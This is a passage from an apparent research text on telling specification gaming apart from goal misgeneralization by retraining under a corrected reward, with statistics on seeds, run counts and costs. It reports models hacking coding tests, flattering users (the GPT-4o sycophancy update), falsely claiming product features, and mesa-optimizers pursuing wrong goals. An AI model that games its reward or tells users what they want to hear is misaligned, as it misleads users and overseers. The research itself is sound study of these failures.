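### Is inoculation a change of specification after all?

A defender of the retraining test can reply that inoculation does change the specification, because the correct reward for an answer depends on what the prompt asks for. A hack deserves a low score when the user asks for a general solution, but it is the right answer when the user asks for code that passes one test and fails on everything else.

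| Prompt | What R gives a hack | What R\* gives a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a general solution | Full reward | Low reward |
| Asks for a hack | Full reward | Full reward |

Wichers and colleagues describe their method similarly, as changing the instructions to match the scoring rather than improving the scoring to match the task. In terms of the retraining test, the reward function stays the same, but the training situations change to ones where R and R\* agree. Like removing the lagoon from the boat race, this hides the flaw in the reward without correcting it.

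The reply is correct about what changes, but it makes the retraining test less useful. If R and R\* agree on every prompt and answer in an inoculated run, then by the earlier proof, a second run under R\* with the same seed is an exact copy. Any hacking that the first model shows under neutral prompts will also appear in the second, and the investigators would usually call it goal misgeneralization. If they had trained on the same problems with the same grading program but neutral prompts, R\* would have scored the hacks differently from R. Retraining under R\* might then have removed the hacking, in which case they would have blamed the reward.

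An inoculated model's good behaviour also depends on how the model generalizes. When every training prompt asks for a hack, the data fits both "always hack" and "hack when asked", and developers are counting on the model to learn the second.

A better match between instructions and scoring also can't explain all of the results. In the experiment with honest examples, the encouraging prompt told the model to special-case if necessary, but the examples showed it not doing so. Removing that prompt made the instructions fit the answers better, yet hacking increased. The reasoning traces could count as bad feedback, but only if R\* scores the model's reasons as well as its code, as in Shah's second story about pull requests. In the maths setting, "Behave as if" and "Respond as if" mean nearly the same thing, yet the difference in wording had a large effect.

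The developers also probably don't want everything their inoculation prompts request. Nobody who trains a model with a prompt calling it a "malicious, evil assistant" intends it to be one, even under that prompt. If R\* follows the developers' actual wishes, it should still penalize the bad answers, so R and R\* disagree. If it follows the literal prompt, they may agree. Investigators have to choose between these definitions before they can compute R\* for any training step.

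One pair of runs tests the effect of the reward under only one framing of the training prompts. To learn whether the reward matters more generally, researchers need to repeat the pair with different training prompts, using the same prompts in run A and run B each time. If correcting the reward removes the failure under ordinary prompts but makes no difference under inoculated ones, they should report both results.

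## How many training runs does a verdict need, and what do they cost?

One pair of runs can't support a verdict, because a rerun with the same reward and a new seed might not show the failure either. Suppose 30 percent of seeds produce a failing system under R and 30 percent under R\*, so correcting the reward has no effect. Developers usually run the test after seeing a failure, so their run A has already failed. Run B has a 70 percent chance of behaving well, and if it does, they will wrongly conclude that the reward caused the failure. To avoid this, they have to repeat both runs with new seeds and leave the original failed run out of the count.

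### Same training score, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and changed only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

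Copies of a model trained on the same examples can generalize very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of their training examples. On new examples of the same kind, all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. A model that only checks for shared words gets such pairs wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

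McCoy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that is closer to the coin agent. Researchers trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some kinds learned the same rule every time, while others learned different rules depending on the seed.

Changing only the order of the training examples can make some runs generalize much worse than others. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tested pretrained networks that judge whether two shapes are the same. The five seeds differed only in training order. In the two set-ups that generalized best, one or two seeds did much worse than the rest on all three sets of unfamiliar images.

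Seeds don't affect every measure equally. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained coding models by reinforcement learning, benchmark scores varied little across three seeds. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. By contrast, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 on one language task over five seeds, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. (It also found no seed that did best everywhere, including the popular choice of 42.)

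Even within one experiment, one measure can vary between seeds while another stays the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, three times with different seeds. The scores varied more between seeds than after any change to the data or training recipe, yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek. Investigators therefore have to measure seed variation for the failure they are studying, since a stable benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the failure will be consistent across seeds.

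Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the randomness. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The resulting difference occasionally makes a language model choose another token, and in on-policy training the changed answer becomes training data. Developers may also use different software for generating answers and for updating the model, and the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, covers this problem. Running the same set-up twice with the same seed shows how much these effects change the result.

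### Chance in the LeetCode runs

In the first version of the LeetCode study, where a model could replace the tests that graded it, the hacking rate in most of the corrected runs either stayed near zero or rose to 40 to 60 percent. An average over such runs may not be close to the rate in any of them. For instance, the 15 percent average under the 90 percent accurate check probably came from one run at about 45 percent and two near zero.

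Rates of 45, 0 and 0 have a standard deviation of 26 points, so their average has a standard error of 26/√3 = 15 points, as large as the average itself. A larger test would hardly help. The uncertainty has two parts:

SE² = s²_runs/n + s²_answers/(n·m),

where n is the number of runs, m is the number of test answers per run, s_runs is the variation between runs and s_answers is the variation between answers from one run. Here m was 1,130 (113 problems with ten answers each), so the second part contributes only about 1 point if the answers are independent. Only more runs can reduce the first part. The second part matters when tests are very small. Verma mentions an evaluation with 36 samples whose ranking changed when it grew to 500.

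The study's significance test accounts only for variation between problems. For each problem, the researchers averaged 30 scores, ten from each of three seeds, and compared these averages between set-ups with a paired t-test. A small p-value means these same trained models would probably differ on new problems too, but it doesn't mean three newly trained models would.

Suppose one of three runs hacks much more than the others and raises the average hacking rate by 15 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points across the 113 problems. The test statistic is then 15/(15/√113) ≈ 10.6, which looks like overwhelming evidence even though the increase comes from a single unlucky run. The researchers warned that looking at only one run would often have led to wrong conclusions.

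Three runs can also miss a common failure. Perfect screening kept hacking rare in the first version's three runs but failed in four of the larger study's ten. If each run has a 40 percent chance of failing, the probability that none of three runs fails is 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. The larger study also trained for twice as long, which may explain part of the difference.

Another group's results can differ by more than variation between seeds would explain. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model as the original study, with the same loophole and for the same number of steps. Their model hacked in 49.8 percent of its answers, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 79 percent in the original.

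Much of this gap probably comes from the test problems. Before training, the model solved 38 percent of the problems that Zhao and colleagues used but about 12 percent of the original ones, and a correct solution can't count as a hack. In both studies, roughly nine in ten of the trained models' wrong answers were hacks. A failure rate from someone else's run A therefore can't replace training under both rewards and testing the resulting models on the same problems.

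### How many runs are enough?

A *permutation test* can treat each run as a single observation. If the reward makes no difference, the labels "R" and "R\*" could belong to any of the runs. The investigators list every way of assigning the labels, and the p-value is the fraction that produce a difference at least as large as the one they saw. With three runs per arm (the runs that share a reward), there are 6!/(3! · 3!) = 20 ways. The lowest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20 = 0.05, which occurs when every R run fails more often than every R\* run. A two-sided test also counts the assignment with the labels swapped, so its minimum is 0.10.

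Jose and Stastny compared four runs that followed training on synthetic documents with five that did not. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, which is what they got. They got the same p-value when they compared the four runs with inoculated ones, even though the gap was larger, because p can't go any lower with so few runs. When they left out the blackmail scenario, the p-values rose to 2/126 and 3/126. They warn that the error bars in their main chart may be too narrow because they pool test samples from different runs.

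Even if every run passes, other runs might fail. If a share q of all possible runs would fail, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes.

| Runs per arm | Smallest two-sided p-value | Highest plausible share of failing runs if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.029 | 53% |
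| 5 | 0.008 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 26% |

Three clean runs under R\* are therefore compatible with a reward under which most runs fail.

Small experiments also miss real effects. Suppose 60 percent of runs fail under R and 20 percent under R\*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this (80 percent *power*) at the usual 5 percent significance level, the investigators need about

n = [1.96√(2 · 0.4 · 0.6) + 0.84√(0.6 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.8)]² / (0.6 − 0.2)² ≈ 22.3,

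or 23 runs per arm and 46 in total. This is a normal approximation, and an exact test needs a few more. Telling 60 percent from 40 percent takes about 97 runs per arm. At the other extreme, if every run fails under R and none fails under R\*, four per arm are enough for p = 0.029. Investigators who start with four and add more if the result is unclear should fix that rule in advance, because repeated checking produces more false alarms.

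### Showing that a failure persists

To say that the failure persists is to claim that the failure rates under R and R\* are similar, and finding no significant difference doesn't establish that. Suppose all five runs fail under R and four of five fail under R\*. A permutation test gives p = 1, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate under R\* extends down to 28 percent, so the corrected reward might prevent most of the failures.

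To show that a failure persists, investigators have to choose a margin before training. They might decide that a correction which prevents fewer than 10 failures per 100 runs is too weak to matter. They then calculate a confidence interval for the drop in the failure rate and conclude that the failure persists only if the whole interval lies below the margin. To show that the rates are equivalent, they also have to rule out an increase as large as the margin.

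Ruling out a drop in the failure rate can take more runs than detecting one. If 90 percent of runs fail under both rewards, about 28 runs per arm give an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 20-point drop, and about 112 give the same chance of ruling out a 10-point drop. Both figures use a normal approximation and a one-sided 95 percent bound.

Fewer runs may be enough if each run has its own failure rate and those rates vary little. Zhao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.8 points for ordinary training. With that spread, ruling out a 10-point drop in the average rate takes about eight runs per arm. Their inoculated models had a standard deviation of 17.4 points under the default prompt, which would raise the number to about 38. Standard deviations from a handful of seeds are rough, so it's safer to plan for more runs.

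Partial persistence is harder to interpret. An average f_B of 0.40 could mean that every R\* system fails in 40 percent of test situations, or that four in ten systems always fail and the rest never do. Investigators should therefore report each run's result along with the average.

Whether all or only some of the R\* runs fail affects the diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where the training data itself favours the wrong rule, and where identically trained models should therefore share the same defect. If nearly all R\* runs fail in the same way, something common to them favours the failure. If only some fail, the training set-up leaves more than one outcome open, and the result of each run depends on chance. In that case, which a single pair of runs wouldn't reveal, the developers could train several systems and keep one that passes, provided they check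 it in situations they didn't use to choose it.

### What the runs cost

The LeetCode experiment was cheap. An ordinary run took about three hours on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. Runs that also stored the model's internal activity took about 3.5 hours on five GPUs and cost about $60 each, or about $3.43 per GPU-hour. At that price, an ordinary run costs about $41.

The 46 runs from the power calculation would therefore take 552 GPU-hours and cost about $1,900, or $2,760 if all of them stored internal activity. Repeating the comparison under three different training prompts would triple the cost, which many research groups could afford.

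Retraining larger models costs much more. Verma describes the published frontier of this kind of training as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on dozens of GPUs for two weeks. If "dozens" means 48 and the hourly price is the same, one run costs about $55,000 and 46 cost about $2.5 million. A team with enough GPUs for only one run at a time would need 92 weeks to finish all 46. The largest commercial runs presumably cost far more, and these estimates leave out staff time and the work of building R\*.

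### Cheaper substitutes

**Smaller models** cost less to train, but they may not show the same failure. For instance, a test on the smaller networks in the traffic simulation would have missed the blocked slip road. Smaller models may also need more runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores varied up to about twice as much as the larger model's. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of runs needed for the same precision.

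**Adapters** are small sets of added weights that developers train while leaving the original network unchanged. The LeetCode study and Jose and Stastny both used them. Investigators who use adapters to diagnose a fully trained system assume that adapter training and full training produce the same failure. They also still need several seeds, since the models that reasoned in Greek were trained with adapters too.

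**Branching from a checkpoint** avoids repeating earlier training, but changing the seed only after the branch can't show how much the results depend on chance in the earlier stages. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for three runs that shared a starting point and reached accuracies of 69.2, 67.7 and 67.2 percent. D'Amour and colleagues varied the seeds for both BERT's pretraining and its fine-tuning, and found that both affected which shortcuts the models used. Branching is enough if developers only want to know how training under R\* would change the checkpoint they already have.

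**Forecasting** uses much shorter branches. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses it to prevent reward hacking while an agent trains.

1. When a new transition brings an unexpected reward, the program makes two copies of the agent.
2. It trains both for l updates, one with the new transition in its data and one without.
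3. It scores both copies with the same frozen estimate of future reward.
4. It keeps the transition only if including it doesn't lower the score.

Each check takes 2l updates plus 2k·n simulated steps, where k is the number of test episodes per copy and n is their length. If the estimate is always within ε of the true score under R\*, the method rejects any transition that would lower the true score by more than 2ε. The estimate has to start from data without hacks, and nothing guarantees that ε is small. In a tomato-watering task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the program scored the copies with a world model whose predictions the bucket didn't distort.

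Opryshko and colleagues checked the method against full training runs on the true reward, with ten seeds in each of seven tasks. Ordinary agents learned to hack, while agents that used the forecasts performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

Investigators could start two short branches where R and R\* first disagree, training one with each reward. This assumes that the failure appears soon after the branch. In the LeetCode runs, hacking began only after about 80 to 100 steps, so two 20-step branches from the start would probably have shown no difference.

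## What is the correct reward when people disagree about it?

The retraining test needs a single R\*, but people often disagree about which behaviour deserves a high reward. The verdict can then depend on whose judgment is used to define R\*, even if everyone agrees on what the system did.

### Would the labelers have preferred a refusal?

InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store is hard to classify partly because OpenAI told its labelers to prioritize helpfulness in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the evaluation standard was what they really cared about. Training on it would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

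If R\* follows the evaluation standard, the advice on theft is a failure, and R was wrong whenever it rewarded such advice. If R\* follows the training standard, the same advice may be what the designers asked for.

Shah and colleagues proposed asking how the labelers would have reacted if the model had politely declined to answer. If they would have preferred the refusal, the feedback was sound and the failure is goal misgeneralization. Otherwise it is specification gaming. But if the labelers were inconsistent, as one of the InstructGPT researchers guessed, the question has no single answer. In Shah's stories about pull requests, by contrast, the programmers judged every training example correctly.

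Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If every comparison were equally contested, the split would be about 84 to 16 (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). The figure covers all kinds of requests, so the split on harmful ones could have been much closer to even. If labelers were evenly split on harmful requests, the reward model would learn to score the advice and the refusal equally, and feedback on those requests would not push InstructGPT toward either one. Its behaviour would then depend on what it had learned from harmless requests. That resembles goal misgeneralization, except that half of the feedback on harmful requests would be wrong under either standard.

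### How often do people prefer agreement?

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should correct, qualify or resist. Agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count, so the definition requires a view about which replies are appropriate.

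*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) collected 266 misconceptions and compared possible replies to a user who believed them. Anthropic's preference model for Claude 2 (a reward model trained on comparisons) scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction in 95 percent of cases. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

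These rates don't carry over to ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates to be as convincing as possible. The crowd-workers also had no internet access, so some may not have known which reply was true.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found the same tendency in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 replies agreeing with it and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

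Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked directly at the human judgments in three public datasets. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who judged | Ties in agreeableness | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers imagining they had written the request | 39.6% | +10.6% | +3.4% |
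| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 51.8% | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 69.8% | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where the user is right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people on Chatbot Arena clearly favoured agreement, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. The two datasets also contain different conversations, so the judges may not account for the whole difference. Even so, "what people prefer" is not a complete definition of R\*.

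### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and more recent data, and had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

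OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

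OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

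Restoring the old model was a way to fix the sycophancy, but it didn't test retraining. The old and new versions differed in more than the thumbs signal, so comparing them can't show how much of the sycophancy that signal caused. A retraining test would compare the new model with one trained the same way but without the signal. OpenAI's posts don't report such a test.

### Three candidates for the correct reward

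Suppose a company trains a chatbot with R set to the user's approval immediately after each reply, and the chatbot learns to agree with users' mistakes. The result of the retraining test depends on which of at least three rewards the company adopts as R\*.

If the correct reward is **the user's approval now**, R\* is the same as R, and retraining would repeat the first run. Replies that users like count as successes even when they confirm a mistake, so there is no failure to explain. By this standard, the GPT-4o update may have done well, since the users in the trial seemed to like it.

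One candidate for the correct reward is the user's later, considered judgment. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came close to running this comparison. They trained small Llama models to advise shoppers who could not see the products' full specifications. In one arm, a simulated customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the customer rated it after making a decision and learning something about how it had turned out.

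They measured the customer's real benefit separately. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product was $400 scored 0.8.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the average benefit fell below zero. In one example, the customer wanted an 8K television, and the model falsely claimed that two of the products were 8K. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and benefit rose, and the model truthfully told the customer that no product qualified. Correcting the reward greatly reduced the failure, so it counts as specification gaming.

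The false claims resemble sycophancy, since they tell customers what they want to hear. But another language model played the customer and supplied the ratings, so the result depends on how realistic that simulation is. Hindsight also helps only if users discover the mistake. People soon find out that they bought the wrong television, but a user who is told that a weak poem is brilliant may stay pleased for years, so weighting long-term satisfaction more heavily could still reward some flattery.

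If R\* rewards accuracy as experts judge it, the chatbot fails whenever it endorses a claim that experts reject, however the user feels about it later. None of these studies trained a chatbot this way, and there are reasons to expect either result.

Sharma and colleagues ran a related experiment without training. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used different scorers to select the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time with the Claude 2 preference model and about 25 percent with an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies highest. A better reward therefore removed most of the sycophancy, and the rest presumably remained because none of the 4,096 replies was truthful.

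A model can also be sycophantic before reinforcement learning begins. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 already was, and concluded that earlier stages of training had probably contributed. If most of a chatbot's sycophancy came from those stages, retraining with expert scores might leave much of it in place.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that illustrates this. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

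r_corrected = r − λA, where A is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it corrects the user.

They derive the smallest λ that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. Even if the correction works perfectly, it removes only the sycophancy that the reward added. An expert-accuracy reward would reduce sycophancy further, but nobody can know by how much without training the model.

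| Candidate for R\* | Is agreeing with a mistake a failure? | Result of retraining | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval now | No, if the user likes the reply | Same as the first run | No failure |
| Later judgment | Yes, if the user comes to regret relying on it | Far fewer failures in simulated shopping | Specification gaming |
| Expert accuracy | Yes | Unknown | Undecided until someone trains the model |

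### Sixty percent against forty

People who apply the same standard can still disagree, so choosing the kind of judgment isn't enough to determine the correct reward. Suppose 60 percent of raters each score a reply that agrees with the user 1 point higher than a correction. The other 40 percent each score the correction 3 points higher, perhaps because they know how much harm the user's mistake could do.

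A reward based on majority vote favours agreement by 60 to 40. A reward based on the mean score favours correction, because supporters of correction add 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points to the mean and supporters of agreement add only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the designers train with the majority reward, the agreeing chatbot has a faulty reward when they treat the mean score as R\*, but no fault when they treat the majority vote as R\*.

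The mean also has a weakness, since it counts one person's 3-point preference as three times as strong as another person's 1-point preference. If the minority's preference were really worth less than 1.5 points, agreement would win under the mean too. Raters could also gain influence by exaggerating.

Developers often avoid scores and ask only which reply is better. This may look like a majority vote, but the result depends on how consistently people choose. If every rater always picks their favourite, agreement wins 60 percent of the comparisons. Reward models such as InstructGPT's instead treat the difference between two rewards as the log-odds of a choice. If individual raters behave that way, a 1-point preference produces the preferred choice 73 percent of the time and a 3-point preference 95 percent. Agreement then wins only

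0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05 ≈ 0.46

of the comparisons, so the learned reward favours correction. Some of the minority's stronger feeling has entered the data through its greater consistency.

Which reply scores highest also depends on the other replies in the dataset. Suppose the raters who always pick their favourite are also shown a blunt correction with no explanation. The 60 percent rank the agreeing reply first, the explained correction second and the blunt one last. The 40 percent rank the explained correction first, the blunt one second and the agreeing reply last. The agreeing reply wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each correction, so its win rates total 1.2. The explained correction wins 40 percent against the agreeing reply and 100 percent against the blunt one, for a total of 1.4.

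If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting reward model of this kind ranks replies by these totals. It therefore puts the explained correction first, although 60 percent of raters still prefer agreement to it. Adding a third reply changed the reward even though no rater changed their mind, and the designers may not realize this.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies such unrecorded differences between raters, which it calls *hidden context*. A dataset in which agreement wins 60 percent of the time might come from two groups with firm and opposite views, or from one group that finds the choice difficult. The designers can't tell which by collecting more comparisons of the same kind unless they also record who made each choice.

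Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for differences between pairs of replies. When a reward model can fit the comparisons exactly, whether it favours agreement depends on the average log-odds across pairs, not on how often agreement wins. Suppose agreement wins 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. The average is

0.9 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09,

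so the reward slightly favours correction although most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. One especially harmful agreeing reply can be enough to tip the balance.

### Can the designers choose R\* without a vote?

One answer to these difficulties is that developers can write down what they want, in a specification or a "constitution", instead of taking R\* from the raters. People or language models then score replies against the text. Shapira and colleagues think their results support supervision based on explicit rules, because it needn't inherit the raters' biases. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further. It argues that sycophancy is a structural result of asking which reply is better, so no amount of preference data can remove it, and that developers should rely on prohibitions instead. The near-zero gap in Community Alignment suggests that this argument is too strong,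 since how developers collect preferences seems to matter a great deal.

A written specification also has to be turned into a numerical reward for each reply, and people can disagree again at that step. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring rubrics for desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

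They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with 20 pairs of rubrics. One rubric in each pair emphasized a value such as empathy or supportiveness, and the other emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the rubrics that emphasized the values and 36.9 percent with their opposites, and it was higher with the former in every pair. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, though, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

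The wording of a specification can therefore cause some sycophancy. But more than a third of the test replies were sycophantic even when the rubric opposed empathy. This doesn't show that a correct reward would fail, because opposing empathy isn't the same as rewarding accuracy. A developer who relies on a written specification has a fixed R\*, but can no longer claim that it represents what users want, and still has to check how the scorer interprets it.

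Developers could instead restrict the test to tasks with checkable outcomes, such as code that must pass a complete set of tests. If the reward for such a task favours a false answer, Shapira and colleagues would call it a specification failure, because a correct checker should distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This restriction allows clean experiments but excludes much of what people ask chatbots about. Bhattacharjee and colleagues need separate categories for claims that experts contest, claims that rest on religion or values, and personal experiences that nobody else can verify. Their automated grader matched human judgments on about 92 percent of examples, but for most of the examples checked, the human labelers had discussed their disagreements before choosing final labels, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people disagree at first.

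Another option is a different R\* for each user. OpenAI observed that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and planned to let them choose among several personalities. Using a separate R\* for each user respects differences in taste, but makes it harder to call any agreement a failure. Personalization can also encourage sycophancy directly. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. They changed the prompt and not the reward, so their result suggests a risk of personalization in general but doesn't test personal rewards.

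The most modest answer is to report every verdict relative to a stated R\*. Investigators would specify who judges a model's replies, when, with what instructions, and how to combine conflicting judgments. They might then report that a chatbot's agreement with medical mistakes is specification gaming relative to the mean score of five physicians, but not a failure relative to the patients' immediate ratings. Both statements can be true, and readers can use the result for the standard they care about.

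This gives up the test's main attraction, a single label. It also lets a developer choose whichever R\* produces the most convenient verdict, unless the investigators fix the candidates before training. It requires more training too, because each candidate that differs from R needs its own set of runs. With ten seeds per arm, the three candidates for the chatbot would take 30 runs, since approval now is already the training reward. Investigators can avoid some of these runs by first scoring the original chatbot's replies under every candidate. If the same replies count as failures under all of them, the disagreement doesn't matter for identifying failures, though the candidates may still train different chatbots.

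## Would a definition by internal goals work better?

A definition based on the system's own goal seems to avoid the dispute over R\*. Investigators could find out what a chatbot is pursuing before anyone agrees on what it should pursue. They would still need a standard for calling the goal wrong, but they would not need to train anything. Some researchers look for the goal inside the network, while others infer it from behaviour.

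### Goals inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

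Training can produce a network that runs such a search. Hubinger and colleagues call this network a *mesa-optimizer*, the objective it uses its *mesa-objective*, and the training reward the *base objective*. In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and we could tell which only by testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

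*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a looser notion. A policy plans towards *internally represented goals* if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of the current situation, what will happen next, and the reward. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, and adds up the predicted rewards. If the reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes, investigators can identify that model as the goal.

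Knowing a policy's goal would help with repairing the policy. Better predictions usually help a policy in new situations, but if PlaNet's reward model were biased, better predictions would help PlaNet plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. But most policies are a single network without labelled parts, so any goal would be implicit in the network's weights and activity.

### Goals inferred from behaviour

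Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes at test:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_G p_agt(τ | G) η_agt(G)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the first line, G is a candidate reward, η_agt(G) is its prior probability, and p_agt(τ | G) is the probability that an agent pursuing G would take the path τ. The sum, called the *agent mixture*, is the probability of the path if the policy is goal-directed. The second line is the corresponding sum for *devices*, which are fixed rules for turning observations into actions. A policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test paths.

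The five-cell corridor shows how this works. The coin is in cell 1, and the agent walks from cell 3 to cell 5. Suppose there are two candidate goals, the coin and the right end, each with a prior of 1/2. Agents sometimes make mistakes, so let them act at random a share ε of the time and average over every ε from 0 to 1, as Langosco and colleagues did in their grid world. An agent heading for the right end takes both steps to the right with probability 7/12, and one heading for the coin does so with probability 1/12. The agent mixture is

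½ · 7/12 + ½ · 1/12 = 1/3.

A device needs a rule for each of cells 2, 3 and 4, so there are eight possible devices. If they are equally likely and make random errors in the same way, the device mixture is 1/4. This is less than the mixture over goals, 1/3, so the walk counts as goal-directed. The probability that its goal is the right end is (½ · 7/12)/(1/3) = 7/8. A longer walk is stronger evidence. For five steps to the right, the mixture over goals is 1/6 and the device mixture is 1/32.

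But if the devices can't observe which cell they are in, only "always left" and "always right" remain. These make exactly the same predictions as the two agents, so the mixtures tie at 1/3. Whether a two-step walk shows a goal thus depends on which devices the investigators allow. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

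Shah and colleagues don't use the mixtures. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, and they explicitly don't require an internal representation or a "desire". A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the model is also capable of the intended goal at test, meaning that it could achieve the goal with a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a few more examples.

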